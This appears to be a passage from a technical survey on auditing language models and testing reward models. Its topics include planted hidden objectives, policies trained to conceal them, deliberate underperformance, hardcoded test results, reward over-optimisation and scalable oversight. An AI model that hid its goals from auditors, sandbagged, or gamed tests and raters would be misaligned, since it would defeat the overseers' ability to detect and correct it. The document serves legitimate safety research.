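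Besides checking whether a method finds planted objectives, testers need to measure how often it raises false alarms. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which again examined policies, describes an automated auditor that reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in about 25% of its sessions, although nobody had planted one. If a tester ran ten independent sessions and accepted any bias reported at least once, the chance of accepting this false one would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The paper instead counts how many sessions report the same bias.

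Another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, used two policies that deliberately underperformed on certain tasks and three harmless decoys that did not. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

### Fifty-six planted behaviours

A game with four teams and one objective is too small to show how reliable a tool is. To measure success rates, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, made 56 policies from Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that describe it. They then trained each policy not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method.

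People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated instead. It questioned each policy, usually with one extra tool, and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess was right. The table shows some of the overall success rates, from 16 runs per policy.

| Extra tool | Success |
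|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The policy continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The policy writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The investigator supplies the first words of the policy's reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the policy more honest | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote a varied set of inputs for the tool. Without this help, the three tools were no better than having no tool. The investigator never tried having the policy continue plain text in two thirds of the runs that allowed it.

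Sparse autoencoders made little difference overall but helped in some cases. For one version of the policy with the AI regulation behaviour, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs without a tool and in 8 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. In another case, the policy cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. The success rates therefore depend on the investigator as well as the tool, and a more capable investigator might do better.

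All 56 policies had a planted behaviour, and the investigator had ten guesses at each, so the figures also don't measure how often it would flag a harmless policy.

How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on policies trained with documents and the milder concealment, and in 22.2% on those trained with conversations and the stronger concealment. On the harder policies, most tools made the results worse.

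The success rate affects what a tester can infer from finding nothing. Even if an audit never raises a false alarm, a failed search with a 51.3% success rate favours the hypothesis that the behaviour is absent by only 1/0.487, or about 2 to 1. At 22.2%, the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1. Repeating the search helps less than one might expect, because some behaviours are consistently easier to find than others. Without extra tools, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 17.

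### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Developers usually still have the network from before the training that worries them. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for what changed by giving both versions of a policy the same ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the old version's score for every possible next word from the new version's and record the 100 words with the largest increases. Words that appear on these lists repeatedly offer clues to what the policy learned. The method needs only next-word scores, not activations.

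The method was tried on an open replication of Marks and colleagues' policy. It found words related to at least a third of the 52 planted biases, without anyone asking about those biases. "Kotlin" ranked fifth, matching a bias about code in that programming language, and "chocolate" ranked eighth. With Spanish or multilingual text, the method also found colour words, which matched a bias about answers in Spanish.

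A word related to a bias gives an auditor a place to look but doesn't identify the bias. An auditor who sees "Kotlin", for example, still wouldn't know that the policy believes reward models penalise a particular way of writing Kotlin code. Some words may also match by chance, since the 52 biases cover chemistry, recipes, maths and many programming languages. A chance match seems implausible for "Kotlin", but less so for "math" or "Tech". Running the method on a version of the model without the planted biases would show how many words match by chance.

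The method may also detect the training documents more than the behaviour. In another experiment, Kocher and colleagues applied it to a policy trained on documents with false facts about baking cakes and writing code. One group of words the method produced consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings.

### Do planted objectives resemble natural ones?

The main reason to doubt the whole approach is that planted objectives can leave traces like those headings. Researchers plant an objective by training a model intensively on one narrow subject, whereas a natural bias may come from many weak influences spread over the training data and leave nothing so easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own policies. Tests on planted objectives may therefore overstate how well these methods detect natural biases.

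More recent evidence suggests that planting can also make an objective harder to find. Success rates on planted objectives may therefore not be upper limits, and a tool that misses most planted biases might still find natural ones. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, argue that the training used to plant an objective often damages a policy in other ways. They re-examined 19 small policies from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which had found that results depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers plant the behaviour.

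Two of these policies showed a planted belief about baking equally often, about 71% of the time, but one of them repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would predict. It displayed words about the planted belief more often in the policy that chatted normally. Across the 19 policies, the logit lens worked best on those closest to the original network, and its success correlated at 0.76 with general knowledge and at 0.61 with conversation quality.

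Their own experiments, however, gave mixed results. They planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in versions of Llama 3.1 8B that answered medical questions, and audited 163 of them. For race, a similar tool revealed more about the bias in policies with better medical accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). For gender, it revealed less in policies that were better at conversation (−0.40). These are correlations, so damage to the policy may not have caused the differences. But they make it hard to say whether success rates from planted cases are too high or too low.

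Researchers can try to make planted cases more realistic. One earlier recommendation was to mix ordinary conversations into the training, which weakens the traces of the planted subject. Kocher and colleagues' method still found relevant words when there was twice as much unrelated text as planted text. However, Wang and colleagues found that mixing in conversations made a policy's written reasoning less like the original's in all six of their comparisons. They prefer to blend the weights of the trained policy with those of the original:

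new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

In the reported example, the age bias was about as frequent at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, but the policy's medical accuracy was closer to the original's. At q = 0.6 or below, the bias was too rare to count as planted.

### What a calibration for reward models would need

Almost all of these success rates come from policies, so we can't assume they hold for reward models. The three best tools in AuditBench all require a model that writes text, which a standard reward model doesn't do. Diff Mining compares next-word scores, which a standard reward model doesn't produce. Autoencoders do work on reward models, but they barely helped AuditBench's investigator. The investigator had no probes to try.

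One advantage of reward models is that developers could plant a bias in much the same way that natural biases arise. They could take ordinary preference pairs, change some of the labels so that answers with a certain feature win slightly more often, and train as usual. Ferrara and colleagues did something close to this for policies, using simulated raters who favoured certain names. Developers could also vary the number of changed labels to measure how weak a bias has to be before a tool misses it.

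Testers could also check whether a tool independently finds natural biases that another method has already established, such as the preference for formatting. This would avoid the artefacts of planting. But somebody has already managed to find these biases, so a tool may again do better with them than with undiscovered ones.

Either way, the tests should include reward models without the bias in question. If a tool raised no false alarms on 20 of these, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a tool that detected 80% of the planted biases would be only about six times as likely to give a positive result when the bias is present as when it is absent.

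## Training a policy against the reward model

Optimising a policy against the reward model can expose biases that testers would not have thought to test for by editing answers. The optimisation searches for the answers that the reward model scores highest, and these will include answers that the model overrates.

The simplest method is *best-of-n*, in which the policy writes n answers to a prompt and the developers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the policy's answers is bad, but the reward model scores these bad answers above all others and ranks everything else correctly. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain a bad answer, so the reward model ranks about 99.8% of pairs correctly. But the developers keep a bad answer whenever the n answers include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

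| Answers drawn | Chance that the chosen answer is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% |

An accuracy test with 1,000 pairs would contain about two of the bad answers, and testers could easily mistake the reward model's errors on them for wrong labels. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers makes the same fault hard to miss.

Reinforcement learning applies similar pressure by changing the policy itself, which can then produce answers it would almost never have written before training. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while quality, measured against the intended goal, falls.

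### A gold model in place of the goal

To see when quality starts to fall, researchers have to measure it for a very large number of answers, which is expensive with human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost by letting another reward model stand in for the intended goal:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They called it the *gold* reward model.
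2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of these labels.
4. The researchers optimised a policy against each smaller model and recorded both scores along the way.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting policy and the optimised one. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 draws. Writing *d* for the square root of the divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold score, with the starting policy's score set to 0:

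best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation counteracts that improvement. Both depend on the smaller reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 draws, and falls back to 0 when *d* is 5. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

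Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Policy size mattered less than expected. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at nearly the same divergence.

The curves also help distinguish random errors from more serious ones. Suppose a reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting high-scoring answers then partly selects for noise that happened to raise the score. If the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of the reward model's score adds only 0.75 points to the gold score on average, but the gold score never declines. Since it did decline, Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't be the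 whole explanation. They attribute the decline mainly to the reward models failing on answers unlike those they were trained on.

The experiment does not measure any difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labellers may choose answers that only appear to match their intentions, and cite a robotic hand that learned to look as though it was grasping a ball. The gold model and the smaller models shared the GPT-3 architecture. If they also shared a bias, for example towards long answers, exploiting it would raise both scores and the experiment would not detect the problem. The gap between the score and the intended goal could therefore be larger in practice.

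### What later experiments added

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and similar methods. Instead of a gold score, it uses the policy's win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting the training for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

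Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of answers follows a bell curve, and *M* comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. Even a perfect learner could do no better than pick the best of those. The expected quality of the best of many random draws grows very slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The largest possible improvement is therefore roughly proportional to

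√(the smaller of log M and the KL divergence)

Under this rule, increasing the data from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million raises the possible improvement by only about 41%. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.7 more units of divergence. Optimising further than the data support risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the rule explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score under best-of-n, while a straight line explained 57%. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, and they suggest testing the rule next with policy training and human preferences.

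### Low error, high regret

Better average accuracy doesn't necessarily protect against over-optimisation. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 theoretical paper by Fluri and colleagues, subtitled "Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret". *Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best available one, measured by the intended goal.

A simple case with one prompt shows how this can happen. Suppose the true reward of each answer lies between 0 and 1, and the error is the average difference between the reward model's score and the true reward over the training data. Choose any small number ε, and suppose that:

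- a worthless answer makes up at most a share ε of the training data;
- the reward model scores that answer 1 and every other answer correctly, and the best of the others is worth 0.9;
- the policy can give any answer, and training continues until it has the highest possible score.

The reward model's error is then at most ε, but the policy always gives the worthless answer, so its regret is 0.9. Reducing ε to a millionth would not change the regret, because nothing makes the policy give answers in the same proportions as the training data.

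If the data cover every answer, a low average error limits how much worse the policy's answer can be than the best one. When each answer makes up at least a share *p* of the data and the average error is ε, no single score can be wrong by more than ε/p. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer can then fall short of the best answer by at most 2ε/p, because the reward model may overrate the chosen answer by ε/p and underrate the best one by ε/p. This shortfall, called regret, is at most 0.008 for four equally common answers and an average error of 0.001. But there are about 10⁴⁷ possible answers of ten word pieces, so at least one must have a share of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

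Developers often limit how far the policy may move from its starting point, which rules out the third condition. But the policy can still come to give the worthless answer often without moving very far. If the starting policy gives that answer 0.1% of the time, raising the rate to 100% takes a KL divergence of 6.9, but raising it to 50% takes only 2.8. Developers can also lower the scores of answers for which there is little data. Aouad and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Zhu and colleagues, in which a policy trained on the ordinary best-fitting reward can fail, while one trained on a more pessimistic estimate succeeds if the data provide enough coverage.

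### How well accuracy predicts training results

High regret at low error might be possible in theory but rare in practice. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same Llama network, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the improvement a policy could achieve by optimising the other model, as a share of the improvement from optimising the gold model directly.

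A reward model's accuracy correlated with this result at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. Developers may see lower correlations, because these reward models differed only in their labels, whereas models from different companies also differ in their networks and training methods.

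How informative an accuracy test is depends on which answers it uses. Razin and colleagues warn that accuracy may be misleading when the answers differ from those the policy writes. But when Wen and colleagues tested only with answers from the policy's starting network, the correlation rose slightly for PPO (from 0.61 to 0.65) and fell for best-of-n (from 0.75 to 0.64). Answer quality mattered more. For PPO, accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because training moves the policy towards high-quality answers, where the reward model has to make finer distinctions.

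*RewardBench 2* shows, with real preference data, that a reward model's benchmark score can be a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on it will perform. Two reward models scored 68.7 and 60.0 on the benchmark, but the policies trained on them with PPO scored 59.8 and 59.5. Other reward models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-n but fell behind in PPO. These models had a different base network from the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

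Lai and colleagues' comparison of Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, described earlier, is more extreme because only one of the two policies collapsed. Lai and colleagues propose replacing accuracy with a *fidelity score*, the share of all pairs for which a judge gives both the right verdict and a rationale that matches the reference. Across the judges they tested, the fidelity score correlated with the trained policies' average results at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

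Much of that difference seems to come from RRM-32B. The paper lists full training results for six other judges, and recalculating the correlations for these six gives a different picture:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, as reported | Accuracy, six judges | Fidelity, as reported | Fidelity, six judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
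| PPE votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The fidelity score still does better than accuracy, but accuracy does much better than the published figures suggest. Six judges are too few for precise estimates, and all six are versions of two Qwen3 networks. Accuracy may be a reasonable guide for comparing similar judges but still miss the occasional one that ruins a policy. For a developer about to start an expensive training run, missing that judge may matter more than the correlation.

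### Ranking errors that do no harm

Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, by penalising errors that have no effect on training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* analyses this with a simplified policy in which each answer has a weight that training raises or lowers. In the simplest case, the weight's logarithm changes at the rate

probability of the answer × (its score − the policy's average score)

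An answer that scores below the average therefore becomes less likely, so giving it a somewhat wrong low score usually does little harm. If the policy almost never gives an answer, that answer's probability barely changes, so an error in its score is also harmless for a limited time. In the paper's proof, the error stays harmless only if the answer's probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. This is consistent with the case of the worthless answer, where training continued until the policy had the highest possible score.

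Some reward model errors even speed up improvement. Suppose the best answer is worth 1 and has probability 0.1%, a mediocre one is worth 0.8 and has probability 10%, and all the others are worth −1. The average is about −0.82. With correct scores, the mediocre answer's weight initially grows 89 times as fast as the best answer's, because the policy gives it so much more often. The policy can then get stuck on the mediocre answer for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves towards the best answer instead.

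The paper uses this analysis to define *harm-aware accuracy*. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever a worse answer scores at least as high as the better one. Harm-aware accuracy ignores the error if the worse answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt. If the better answer scores 0.2 and the worse one 0.4, this counts as an error for a policy with an average of 0.3 but not for one with an average of 0.5. The same reward model can therefore have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

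To test the measure, the researchers trained four starting policies with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted how much a policy improved better than ordinary accuracy did, but none of the correlations reached 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a correlation below about 0.55 could plausibly be due to chance, so neither measure is a dependable way to choose a reward model for a given policy.

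### Finding the part that failed

Since accuracy predicts training results so poorly, developers may prefer to train a policy and look at what it does. But this brings back Duhem's problem, because a bad result then has more possible causes, including the reward model, the starting policy, the training algorithm and the final evaluator (whoever or whatever judges the trained policy). Pan and colleagues point out that the effect of a reward is hard to separate from the effects of the learning algorithm, the data, the value estimates and the way the policy generates its answers.

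Developers can separate the effects of the reward model, the starting policy and the algorithm by varying one at a time. If they suspect that reward model A is faulty, they could compare it with reward model B, which has a different origin, and with a program that checks answers to maths or coding tasks. The program is a control that shows whether the policy and algorithm can produce an improvement when the reward is sound. They could test each reward with two starting policies, using both best-of-n and PPO. The table gives invented results, as changes in the percentage of correct answers.

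| Source of the reward | Best-of-n, policy 1 | Best-of-n, policy 2 | PPO, policy 1 | PPO, policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | −3 | −2 | −8 | −6 |
| Reward model B | +4 | +3 | +6 | +5 |
| Program | +9 | +8 | +12 | +10 |

These results would point to reward model A. Quality falls whenever A supplies the reward and rises whenever something else does, whichever policy and algorithm the developers use. Best-of-n is particularly informative because it changes no weights and uses no value model, so a training failure can't explain the drop of 2 to 3 points. Other patterns would point elsewhere:

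| Result | Likeliest source of the problem |
|---|---|
| Quality falls under PPO with every reward, but not under best-of-n | The training algorithm or its settings |
| Quality barely changes with any reward, but only for policy 2 | Policy 2, which may rarely give good answers |
| Quality falls only when A trains policy 2 | The combination of A and policy 2 |
| Quality falls with both A and B, but not with the program | A fault that both reward models share |
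| One evaluator reports a fall and another a rise | At least one of the evaluators |

Three rewards, two policies and two algorithms make 12 combinations, but the six that use best-of-n require no training. Running each of the other six three times, to measure how much results vary by chance, takes only 18 training runs. Adding evaluators requires no more runs, since they can judge the same answers.

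For a fair comparison, developers should first check that the reward model's own score rose, to rule out the reward-result gap. They should also give all the rewards a similar spread over the starting policy's answers, because Razin and colleagues showed that small differences in score slow training. Finally, they should compare whole curves instead of end points, since a reward model might look harmful only because its run had gone further past the peak. KL divergence can help match runs that use the same algorithm, but not runs that use different ones, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement.

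The third row of the second table is the hardest to interpret. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* argues that a reward model's quality depends on the starting policy and the algorithm. If A works well for policy 1 and badly for policy 2, there may be no answer to whether A or policy 2 is at fault. The developers can still conclude that the training claim holds for policy 1 but not for policy 2.

A follow-up can test the reward model without any assumptions about training. The developers take answers from before and after training, score them with A, and ask independent experts which they prefer. Suppose A scores the new answer higher for 95% of prompts, but the experts prefer the old one for 60%. Then A disagrees with the experts on at least 55% of prompts. Optimisation has produced test pairs that people would be unlikely to write themselves, and testers can edit them to find out which feature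 A overrates.

### An evaluator with the same bias

All of this depends on the final evaluator being accurate. Suppose training on reward model A makes answers 300 words longer and lowers their real quality by 1 point. An evaluator that adds half a point for every 100 extra words would score the new answers 0.5 points higher. In the crossed experiment, A might then look like the best reward model. Varying the policy and the algorithm would not reveal the mistake, and neither would adding a second evaluator with the same length bias.

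An evaluator can also make the opposite error. If it deducts half a point for every 100 words, it would report a loss of 0.5 points even if the longer answers were really 1 point better, and the developers might discard a sound reward model.

Human evaluators don't necessarily solve this problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that when human approval is used for both training and evaluation, their failures will be correlated. This happened in the experiment described earlier, where raters' scores rose after RLHF while a stand-in for the truth fell.

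A benchmark can also use similar criteria to the final evaluation. Ma and colleagues report that their benchmark of personal taste predicts the results of best-of-n and PPO better than earlier benchmarks do. But they used the same kind of personal criteria to build the benchmark and to judge the trained policies. This is reasonable if the criteria capture what users want, but any flaw in them would affect both the benchmark and the evaluation, and could make the benchmark seem more predictive than it is.

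Even evaluators without an obvious bias can disagree because they measure different things. Lai and colleagues trained a policy against a judge that had been trained only to give correct verdicts. The policy's score rose from 72.8 to 84.3 on WildBench, a test based on real users' requests, but fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on the 2025 AIME maths competition. A developer who looked only at WildBench would call the training a success. The maths result has better independent support because the problems have known answers, but the competition covers a much smaller part of what people want from the policy.

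## Tasks that people cannot judge

Many tasks that people want AI systems to do have no known answers, unlike the problems in a maths competition. A manager who can't program, for example, can't tell whether a piece of code is safe. When raters can't distinguish a good answer from one that only looks good, their labels no longer provide an independent standard for testing the reward model.

Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of programs and correctly pick the better one in 800. In each of the other 200 pairs, one program has a security flaw that the raters can't see, so they choose at random. A reward model that tracks the intended goal will match the 800 correct labels and about 100 of the random ones, for a score of about 90%. A reward model that only predicts the raters' approval will score about the same. If the flawed programs look tidier and the raters always prefer them, the model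 that predicts approval will score higher, because it reproduces the raters' mistakes. More time would help raters who missed the flaw through limited attention, but these raters don't know enough to find it.

### Withholding the experts' answers

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. In 2021, Cotra proposed studying it with a design called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which an AI system is better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable work from the system by any method they like, but without the experts' help. The experts judge the result only at the end. For example, people with no medical training might try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, and doctors would then check the advice.

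*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter language model. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others concerned 5,000-word stories that participants had five minutes to read. Existing answer keys replaced the experts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

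| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone, but the figures come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded one unusually strong performer from each group. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question. In the full design, they would have to work out for themselves when their method was reliable, and they weren't very good at this. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

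The gain doesn't necessarily mean that people could tell when the model was wrong. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options. They will get 55% right (40% + 15%). If a model is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, and the person defers to it whenever they don't know the answer, they will get 76% right (40% + 36%). These invented numbers nearly reproduce the results for the exam questions, even though the person never evaluates anything the model writes. The person's advantage over the model alone disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

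In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. But harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this isn't conclusive.

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment in which 192 people each answered four two-option questions about law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Few of them could answer the questions without help. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to the model, but they would have reached 75% by always accepting its original answers.

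Each participant had one question that the model first answered incorrectly, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways. So only about one person in five overcame the model's mistake through the kind of probing that oversight requires. Showing people arguments for both options made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

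### Dividing the work

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got better results by asking people to judge only the cases where an AI system was unsure. The task was to decide whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence as the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority.

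The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and individual people on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 0.62 or lower, the fact-checker was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. Using the majority vote only for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict. Seeing the verdict and confidence made people rely on the fact-checker too much.

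The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 because it worked well on these same sentences, so the result may look slightly better than it should. The improvement may also be temporary. As people gained experience, the evidence stopped helping them, and the forms of assistance that pushed them towards a verdict made them less accurate. Developers who use such assistance to label training data would have to keep measuring whether it helps. They would also need another way to find the fact-checker's confident errors, because people never see the sentences it is confident about.

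The reference labels in this study came from more careful human raters, so the method depends on somebody being able to judge the sentences. Sandwiching in general also depends on having a capable judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the design for people who want software but can't fully specify it or check the result. An expert stays out of the work and judges only how well the final document matches what the user intended. The expert has to know this intention to score the document, so the design tests whether a method conveys a goal that somebody has already identified.

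If a method succeeds in such experiments, researchers have evidence that it works on tasks experts can judge. To rely on it for tasks experts can't judge, they must assume that it will keep working on harder problems and with more capable systems.

Bowman and colleagues also kept the model fixed. A policy trained on the judgements of assisted raters could learn to produce the answers that best fool them, much as best-of-n finds the answers that a reward model overrates. A sandwiching experiment would have to include such training to show whether the method still works under it.

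### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, a weaker AI model takes the place of the human supervisor. The researchers train a strong model on the weak model's labels and see whether it becomes more accurate than its supervisor. They can then measure how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

share of the gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

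Suppose a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels but would score 90% if trained on correct ones. The strong model has then recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. Burns and colleagues found that strong models usually outperformed their weak supervisors, but that ordinary training left much of the gap unrecovered.

A strong model trained on a weak model's labels can outperform the weak model when the labeling errors follow no pattern. Suppose the weak model labels 80% of proofs correctly and its errors are random. The strong model can't predict the errors, so it does best by learning what distinguishes sound proofs, and it could end up almost always right. But if the weak model accepts every proof that ends confidently, the strong model can learn to do the same.

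The design therefore tests whether a strong model learns the intended task or its supervisor's mistakes. To apply the results to human supervisors, researchers must assume that people's mistakes are no easier to imitate than a small network's. That may be false, because language models learn from human writing, which contains many mistakes. The share's denominator also requires correct labels, so researchers can't calculate the share for a task nobody can judge.

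Developers can also train a model only on easy cases, which people judge reliably, and hope that it generalizes to hard ones. This avoids wrong labels, but developers still need some hard cases with known answers to check whether the model generalizes.

### Modelling what raters believe

These methods all try to obtain better labels or to learn despite bad ones. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead propose reinterpreting the labels according to what the raters believed. The robotic hand that only seemed to grasp a ball got good marks because raters believed it was holding the ball. Developers who knew this could conclude that the raters value grasping and reward the hand for actually doing it.

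In their model, a person values an answer for its *features*, and each feature adds to or subtracts from the total:

true value = sum of (strength of each feature × value of that feature)

rating = sum of (strength the rater believes each feature has × value of that feature)

The two formulas contain the same feature values. If developers know which features an answer has and which ones the rater believes it has, they can work out the feature values from the ratings and then calculate the answer's true value.

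One of Lang and Forré's examples is about code with a security flaw. Here is a simplified version with invented ratings:

| Program | What is true of it | What the rater believes | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Works, has a flaw | Works | 4 |
| B | Works, is simple | Works, is simple | 5 |
| C | Works, has a flaw | Works, has a flaw | −1 |

Suppose the developers have ratings only for A and B. They can infer that working is worth 4 points and simplicity 1 point, but the ratings contain no information about flaws, because the rater hasn't noticed one. A flaw could be worth −5 or +10 points, and both would fit the ratings. With the rating for C, they can calculate that a flaw is worth −1 − 4 = −5 points. The true value of A is then 4 − 5 = −1, although the rater gave it 4.

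Lang and Forré define *ambiguity* as the differences in true value that remain possible even when every rating is known. There is no ambiguity if the true features of every possible answer are a weighted sum of feature combinations that the rater believed they saw. For example, nobody has rated a simple program with a flaw, but adding the believed features of B and C and subtracting those of A gives this combination. Its true value is therefore 5 + (−1) − 4 = 0.

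The rater can thus misjudge some answers without ruining the inference, as long as they recognise each important kind of flaw at least sometimes. Prior knowledge can also make up for missing ratings. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child is known to like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, so ratings of three stories are enough to work out the values of four features.

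This calculation depends on knowing what the rater believed. Suppose the developers think that the rater noticed the flaw in A but missed it in C, when the reverse is true. They will calculate that working is worth −1, simplicity +6 and a flaw +5. These values fit all three ratings perfectly, but a reward model based on them would favour insecure code. The developers can't detect the mistake from the ratings alone, so they need separate evidence of what the rater noticed.

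Nobody is likely to know a rater's beliefs exactly, or even every feature the rater cares about, so Lang and Forré require only a belief model that *covers* the rater's. One model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. For instance, a rater may treat all security flaws alike, while the developers' model distinguishes flaws that leak passwords from flaws that let strangers run commands. The developers' model covers the rater's because it can give both kinds of flaw the same value.

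Lang and Forré prove that if a covering model leaves no ambiguity, any feature values that fit the ratings in that model also give the true values, so the developers don't have to know the rater's actual features. But a broader model usually needs more data or more prior knowledge. In the example, the rater would have to notice each of the two kinds of flaw in at least one program, unless the developers already knew that the rater considers both kinds equally bad.

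To build a covering model, Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's activations as the features. Developers would run the model once normally, to represent what is true of an answer, and once with an instruction to think like a typical human rater. They would train a probe to predict the ratings from the second set of activations, then apply the same probe to the first set to calculate true values.

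Lang and Forré present no experiments for this proposal. They say its most speculative part is making the second set of activations match what people really believe, since a language model that writes like a typical rater may still represent the flaw internally. The theory also assumes that raters give numerical ratings. If they chose between answers instead, some of its guarantees would no longer hold, because the total strength of the features can differ between answers.

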